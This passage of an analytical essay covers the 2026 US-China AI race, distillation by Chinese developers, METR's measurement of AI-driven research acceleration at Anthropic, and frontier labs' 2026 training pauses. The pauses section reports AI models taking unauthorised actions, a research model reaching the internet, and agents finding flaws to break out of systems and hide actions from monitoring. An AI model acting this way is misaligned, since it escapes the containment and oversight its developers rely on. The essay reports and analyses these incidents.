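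Chinese developers and their government therefore seem to want somewhat different things. The developers compete with American companies to build the best models, while the government will let them lose ground for a few years if that makes the country more self-sufficient. The H200 decision is also consistent with the government seeking self-sufficiency to prepare for a longer race.

### Chinese reactions and the dialogue

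Chinese officials dismissed the slowdown calls of September 2026 as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, added that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had made this response likely. In it, he warned that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger, and proposed that democracies keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves room to slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan to slow down only once China was safely behind.

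The day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI could threaten the country's political security. He named Claude and GPT as models that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they had already agreed to safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and scheduled the next round of talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

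A channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents would be difficult to run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

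In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new limits on remote access to chips. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. The agreement resembles a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

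Trump reportedly said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, but he also told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. The channel between them might still prevent an accident from becoming a crisis, and officials who are used to talking to each other would find it easier to negotiate limits later.

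### What a US slowdown would do to China

Trump's case for speed assumes that China would keep its pace if America slowed down. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that China probably would not, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones.

Much of this dependence comes from fast-following, which means staying close behind a leader at lower cost by using its ideas, methods or model outputs. One form is distillation, in which a developer asks one model questions and trains another on the answers. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes that experiment and reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million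 messages from its models in five months. China denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind. This is close to Epoch AI's average of 7 months, though its estimates of the gap since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months. The rest of the calculation comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. It estimates that the 16-to-1 American advantage in computing power should, on past trends, put American developers about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

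These figures imply that each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a developer's lead. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, they would therefore lose about half of a 6.5-month lead but stay ahead. That holds only if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power then stays fixed. If American computing power were permanently capped, the lead would keep shrinking as China added chips.

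The same method works for a slower pace. Suppose American developers drop to half speed, and Chinese developers can always copy what the Americans had 6.5 months earlier. Suppose also that without copying, the Chinese would start 13 months behind and advance at the old pace. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, counting from the American level when the slowdown begins.

| Months since the slowdown began | American level | Chinese level by copying | Chinese level without copying | American lead |
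|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.5 | −13 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 | −6.5 | 3.25 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 19.5 | 9.75 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 26 | 13 | 9.75 | 13 | 0 |

The American lead halves at first, because Chinese developers are still learning from models that the Americans built before slowing down. China then moves at half speed too for 13 months, until its own work takes it further than copying would. It catches up 26 months after the slowdown begins, but would need only 13 if it could keep its present pace without American help. A complete American halt would be riskier, since China would catch up in 6.5 months and pull ahead after 13. Chinese developers could also catch up sooner than the table suggests by combining copying with their own work.

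ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes American developers hold finished models back for safety tests. If American developers waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models might stay about the same, while the gap between their best unreleased models could grow. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all that money would go to Chinese companies.

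### How much does copying explain?

The 6.5 months from distillation is the weakest number in this argument. DeepSeek's experiment shows that a small model can learn a great deal from a much stronger one made by the same company. It is weaker evidence of how much a large model near the frontier gains from a rival's answers. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations.

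*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly prepare a model for later training. The big gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from what works. Chinese companies could also pay experts at home to write the data they now copy, but they prefer copying because it is much cheaper.

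ChinaTalk partly answers this by describing advantages of following other than distillation. Chinese developers can buy the tasks used in reinforcement learning months after American ones, at a much lower price, and can skip methods that have already failed elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that copying can help a developer catch up, but overtaking the leader requires faster innovation, which is hard with fewer chips.

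In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil rivals' models, because a company that copied could close the gap but would struggle to get ahead. He acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind, which gives some support to ChinaTalk's view that copying matters. But at least one rich Chinese company is preparing to do without copying, so a long American slowdown might have less effect than a short one.

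American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China should fall further behind, which would give American developers more room to slow down. But China would also be less likely to slow down with them if it copied less.

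America's lead over China may already be growing, but estimates disagree. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the gap could reach nine months, and that Zhipu AI had allegedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. A US government centre found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and the gap growing, while an independent index showed the gap roughly constant (The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. ChinaTalk's conclusion that America could slow down somewhat without losing its lead is plausible if the lead is near the upper end of these estimates, but a four-month lead would leave little room for error.

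### Voters, data centres and Congress

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. This opinion has already affected votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California and New York passed laws on frontier developers later that year. But in December Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win.

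Opposition to data centres is a clearer case of balancing feedback. As companies build more data centres, more people worry about electricity prices, water and noise, and permits become harder to get. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects in the second quarter of 2025. That August, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre. But a company that loses in one town can try another, and the four biggest spenders still plan to invest more in 2027 than in 2026.

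Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. In November 2026, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which should make such proposals easier to advance, though a president who opposes them can still veto them.

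Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. Companies can thus use money from fast growth to weaken the rules that might slow it, which connects the two loops. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group, so not all of the industry's money favours speed.

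In China, the Communist Party's wish for control slows AI development, much as public opinion does in America. Trivium China describes a government trying to balance competitive models against security risks and its own ability to control them. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) says the government was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models in the summer of 2026. Washington had briefly cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's top models. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to restrict its companies as well as help them.

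Politics both reinforces and restrains the race, and in the United States the reinforcing effect has been stronger so far. Opponents have won votes and stopped individual projects, but they have not reduced national spending on data centres or persuaded the White House to accept a slower pace. The reinforcing effect depends on the belief that any American slowdown would hand China the lead, but ChinaTalk's analysis puts that belief in doubt. If a president stopped believing it, federal policy could change quickly, as it did on Trump's first day in office.

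## AI that speeds up AI research: measurements from inside Anthropic

Customers, investors and governments speed up AI development by changing what a developer gains from moving fast. AI systems that help with AI research speed up the work directly. A company with patient investors and no rivals would still get this boost unless it stopped using its own tools.

### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose that growth in staff and chips adds 10 points a year to the score of a developer's models on some test. Better models also speed up research, so each point gained in one year adds half a point to the next year's gain. The developer gains 10 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 17.5 in the third, and the yearly gain levels off near 20, twice what growth in staff and chips would add alone. If staff and chips then stop growing, the yearly gain falls to 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and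 keeps shrinking.

If each point gained adds 1.2 points the next year instead, the yearly gains are 10, 22, 36 and 54, and they never level off. Even if staff and chips stop growing after the fourth year, the gains keep rising, to 64 and then 77. The gains settle at a steady pace only if each point adds less than one point the next year. That pace is then an attractor, meaning that a developer in the earlier case would climb back towards 20 points a year after one bad year.

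*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case a "self-sustaining acceleration". It defines the threshold using algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given capability. The loop is above the threshold if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, with no growth in staff or chips.

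### What METR found

The most detailed evidence from inside a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. The data they saw included test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list as reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

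Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That check would have helped in judging a company that was calling for pacing.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. Bot Mutiny adds that other reasonable choices in the analysis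 gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This can't be measured directly, because there is no record of the same year at Anthropic without Claude. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which answers a doubt Todd raised in the spring about Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* However, it thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few important contributions on its own.

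The speed-up from AI looks smaller when measured closer to the finished models. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The models improved only about twice as fast.

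Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the whole company. If half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster.

### What Anthropic removed

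Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need both to judge whether the loop is near its threshold. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

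Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis.

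Secrecy here serves both safety and profit, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. McCandlish also assumes that rivals could use what Anthropic has learned, which matters to whether one company can get far ahead of the others.

### Anthropic's lower figures

Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Its public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae explains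 that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Some of the remaining gap comes from what each figure counts. METR's doubling includes every cause of faster progress. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level.

METR nevertheless criticised the August report, saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The difference between 1.8 and 2 is much smaller than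 the uncertainty in either number, but it matters when a safety policy sets a threshold there.

### A steady public index

Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024, and that rate did not double in the past year. The index tracks the best public models from all developers, whereas METR studied one developer and included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

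When METR included models from all developers in its own analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Later releases should help settle this, because if Anthropic's unreleased models are as good as their scores suggest, Epoch's index should start to climb faster once these or equally capable models are released.

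Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures of capability. The fourth showed no acceleration. Several things changed at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. Changes like these can raise the pace once, after which progress continues steadily at the faster rate.

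Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 could be another such step. The public pace appears fast and roughly steady. Anthropic's internal pace has probably risen, but one year of data is too little to tell whether it is still rising.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to keeping up the current pace of progress without more people or chips. On the figures they use, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on Epoch's index, so for AI to sustain this progress alone, each 7-point gain would have to roughly triple research effort. They put the threshold at about 15 per cent more research productivity per point. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers.

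This is consistent with METR's finding, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving, while Cunningham and colleagues asked whether that speed could sustain itself. If the feedback loop is at 9/15, or 0.6, of the threshold for sustaining itself, each point gained from people and chips eventually becomes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 points. The loop could therefore more than double the pace of development and still fade if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

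Their estimate is fragile because reports of how much AI helps individual engineers probably exaggerate its effect on whole projects, which would put the true figure below 9 per cent. But the effect has been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They are also not entirely independent of METR, since Cunningham and one of his co-authors work there.

Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most with tasks where it can quickly check the result. If training depends on two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them, the total falls only by about half. Progress then depends on the other step. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, would not guarantee a lasting acceleration either, because the difficulty of finding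 new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

thezvi takes a much more alarming view, noting that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's failure to find a bottleneck gives that view some support. But the extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will continue, and neither the steady public index nor the estimate of 9 per cent gives much reason to expect that. The redacted evidence might.

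### One leader or a faster race

Above the threshold, a fixed delay produces a growing gap. In the runaway example, a follower that stays exactly one year behind the leader trails by 10 points after the first year and by 54 after the fourth. In the slower example, the same delay never produces a gap of more than 20 points. If a leader's advantage kept growing, rivals might eventually have no realistic chance of catching up, which would end the race.

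The prospect of such an ending would make the race more dangerous beforehand. If a developer expected the first company across the threshold to win everything, it would have good reason to skip a few months of testing, like the UNSAFE developers in the model by Han and colleagues.

Other developers also use AI to speed up their AI research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Rivals can also hire Anthropic's researchers, and they can copy the leader's methods, as Chinese developers do. But they can't use Anthropic's newest models for their own research until Anthropic releases them. A waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one would reduce this advantage.

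If followers keep up, the race continues at a higher speed, and a developer that holds back loses more ground to rivals that keep working. A six-week delay loses a little over one point of progress at 10 points a year, and more than two at 20 points a year. Faster progress makes a delay matter more even if the loop never reaches its threshold.

Telling these apart would require the dates on which each company's best internal model reached the same scores. If rivals always took about four months to match Anthropic, they would not be falling further behind in time, although the gap in capability could still grow. If they took four months, then six, then nine, Anthropic would be pulling away. Public release dates are a poor substitute because a company can keep a finished model to itself.

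Finding out how close the loop is to its threshold requires different data. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They think companies could publish these figures, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress. A similar review of OpenAI or Google would also help, because a study of one company can't show whether its rivals are keeping up.

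## The pauses of 2026 and what rivals did

A delay sets a developer back further when research moves faster, yet several frontier developers stopped some of their work in 2026. None of them had done so in 2023, when progress was slower and thousands of people asked them all to stop at the same time.

### The letter of 2023

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and said governments should impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

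No frontier developer paused in 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he had not agreed to a pause, and the company kept working on GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after calling for a pause.

Nobody learned from the letter how rivals would respond to a real halt, because most of the people who signed it had no training run to stop and no developer paused first. The events of 2026 come closer to a test, since companies with powerful models in training did stop some of the work.

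### Who stopped what

Most of the 2026 halts followed incidents in which AI models acted outside the limits set for them during testing or training. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the earlier stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
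| OpenAI, summer (disclosed 18 August) | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Some other research, and work on products | Stronger containment and monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer (disclosed 18 August) | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs | More evidence that the model would behave as intended | Restarted 28 August |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work on Astra that did | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Astra released 3 September |
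| Anthropic, summer (disclosed about 1 September) | Hacking tests of unreleased models and higher-risk RL | Other training, and releases | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks for RL, with some still on hold |
| Meta (disclosed by mid-September) | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October |
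| OpenAI, 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | October release dropped |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Start of pre-training for its next model | Other research and existing products | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI's first response was broader than the two-week pause suggests. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that right after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had restarted its largest RL run but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

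OpenAI delayed Astra under the rule on critical capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run yet.

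Anthropic paused both testing and training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a halt to outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, a shorter halt to its own tests, and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise. Most RL had resumed by the time the company disclosed the pauses. The rest was waiting for a manual review or better monitoring software, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, at about the same time, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the company had probably finished training it well before and had spent the last few weeks clearing it for release.

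OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it fixed those flaws before restarting. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

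OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This halt differed from a pause in training because the model already existed, and OpenAI gave up sales it could have made within weeks.

Anthropic said that no safety or security incident had prompted its November delay. *Anthropic hits pause on release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if the model is not safe and secure enough by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved.

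Reports disagree about whether Anthropic stopped releasing models too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but notes that the company had updated its best models in recent months. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* mentions only "some" postponed launches, which is more consistent with those updates.

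### Rivals often found out too late

A rival can't match a pause it doesn't know about. OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause on 18 August, when it already knew how long the pause had lasted. Anthropic disclosed its summer pauses after most of the work had restarted. OpenAI announced its September pause while it was under way, but did not reveal until 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A competitor that wanted to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have paused about three weeks longer.

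Players in the laboratory race could see and copy each other's caution, but for most of 2026 AI developers could not see whether their rivals were being cautious. The fact that rivals did not copy each other's caution during the summer is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to follow a pause they could see.

Late disclosure also makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI influenced each other. Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause, but it may not have been following OpenAI. Its pauses came after its own incidents in July and lasted several weeks, so they probably began before OpenAI disclosed anything. Two companies that discover the same kind of problem in the same month may both pause without reacting to each other. This is the same identification problem as in Richardson's arms races, except that here the rivals are slowing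 down.

### Attempts to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies and others signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, explains that the letter asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed it, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". With that slowdown, AI development would still speed up, but by less than it otherwise would. An outsider therefore could not conclude that pacing had failed just because capabilities were rising faster than before.

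Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went much further than the letter. He argued that no one at a frontier laboratory should be working on capabilities, even without an agreement. In his view, the developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger is great and one laboratory stopping makes it easier for others to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz did not think the danger was yet great enough to justify a laboratory stopping alone, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

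If Irving is right, the developers' situation is closer to the stag hunt, but one company's halt may not be enough. In the earlier example, caution collapsed when only five of the ten developers were cautious. Two companies pausing some of their work for a few weeks may have been too few.

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders urged Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to stop, in a letter quoting their companies' earlier commitments to halt development if they could not make it safe. Anthropic had already dropped its firm pledge. OpenAI had just restricted its work on Astra, but Altman still planned to release the model soon.

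In September the chief executives began to talk about a joint slowdown. On the 11th, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. Earlier that week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

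Amodei published his call for pacing the next day. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists its three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to involve authoritarian ones. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, and pointed to Meta's own delay as an example of a company acting on its own.

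The companies made progress on the first step, which barely slows them down. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step would limit speed directly, and the companies had not settled how to measure it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that they were making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They also published OpenAI's progress over time on one measure, perplexity, hoping others would adopt it. Several chief executives had said in September that they wanted a joint slowdown, sincerely or not, but none had promised to slow by a particular amount.

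### What competitors did during the pauses

Other developers kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held work back. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental model nine days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, but restricted access at first. Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause.

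These launches are poor evidence that rivals took advantage of the pauses. A company needs months to train a new model, so work on all of these began before the pauses they coincided with. A rival could have reacted faster by cutting its final tests or bringing a launch forward, but outsiders would have seen only the launch date. A rival that responded by starting a larger training run might not have a model to release until 2027.

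Some of the richest potential competitors showed little interest in catching up. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading. They can be comfortable with this because both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive made his comment in July, before OpenAI disclosed its pause, so he cannot have been reacting to it. Still, their lack of interest suggests that a leader who slows down may face fewer companies eager to take its place than people assume.

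Customers did not leave the companies that paused, at least not immediately. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, which included both of its pauses, and Anthropic's grew almost as fast. OpenAI's revenue then barely rose in October and November, the two months after it dropped the GPT-6.1 Astra release. This could be a delayed effect of its caution. However, the reported causes included competition from Anthropic, which had held back some of its own launches, so some customers may have left OpenAI for reasons other than its caution.

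There is also little sign of researchers leaving for faster companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four people who had recently left OpenAI, all of whom had worked on ethics, safety or the company's mission. Several safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic by November, some because they thought it was bringing recursive self-improvement closer. If slowing down made a developer lose staff, as a race implies, most of those leaving should be people who want to build models faster.

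### A brief interruption

A sceptic could argue that the pauses were too short to matter. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the company released its most capable model between them. METR estimated, based partly on models that finished training between July and October, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However much the summer pauses slowed Anthropic, it was still moving faster than in the previous year.

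The known cost was also small. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter, or more than $9 million an hour, so even the higher figure is less than two hours' spending. The estimate excludes the cost of lost research time, which OpenAI has not published.

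Some of the restraint may have served the companies' own interests. Siegler mentions the suspicion that they wanted to slow their spending before listing their shares, or had run out of computing power. Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter, so it gave up less by postponing a training run. But that shortage would not explain why it moved more than 100 technical staff to other work.

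Each company also decided for itself when it had done enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Axios objected that nothing ensures the companies will take that time, and that market pressure will help determine how long they wait.

### A cost that leaders could bear

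The companies did stop, which supports the more hopeful reading. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Companies have reason to exaggerate their sacrifices, but a developer that believed any delay would be fatal would not have paused twice in one summer and then cancelled a release.

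Anthropic's six-week pause is long for this industry, where the median lead of a top model has lasted only about seven weeks. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. On those figures, six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but no more than a quarter of the lead over China. The finished model need not be six weeks late, however, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the pause, and training may then go faster.

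The reasons for the halts also changed over the year. Most of the summer halts followed incidents, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after tests suggested a dangerous ability. Anthropic, by contrast, described its November delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. This is a small move towards restraint as a policy, though one case can't establish a trend.

Some of the changes that outlast the pauses may slow development more than the pauses did. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that work proceeds about a sixth more slowly, which over 12 weeks is equivalent to stopping it for two. The effect on OpenAI as a whole is smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of its research and the company can buy more chips. But the monitoring keeps adding to the delay every month, even after a pause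 has ended. Anthropic plans a similar lasting delay, a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

### What to look for in 2027

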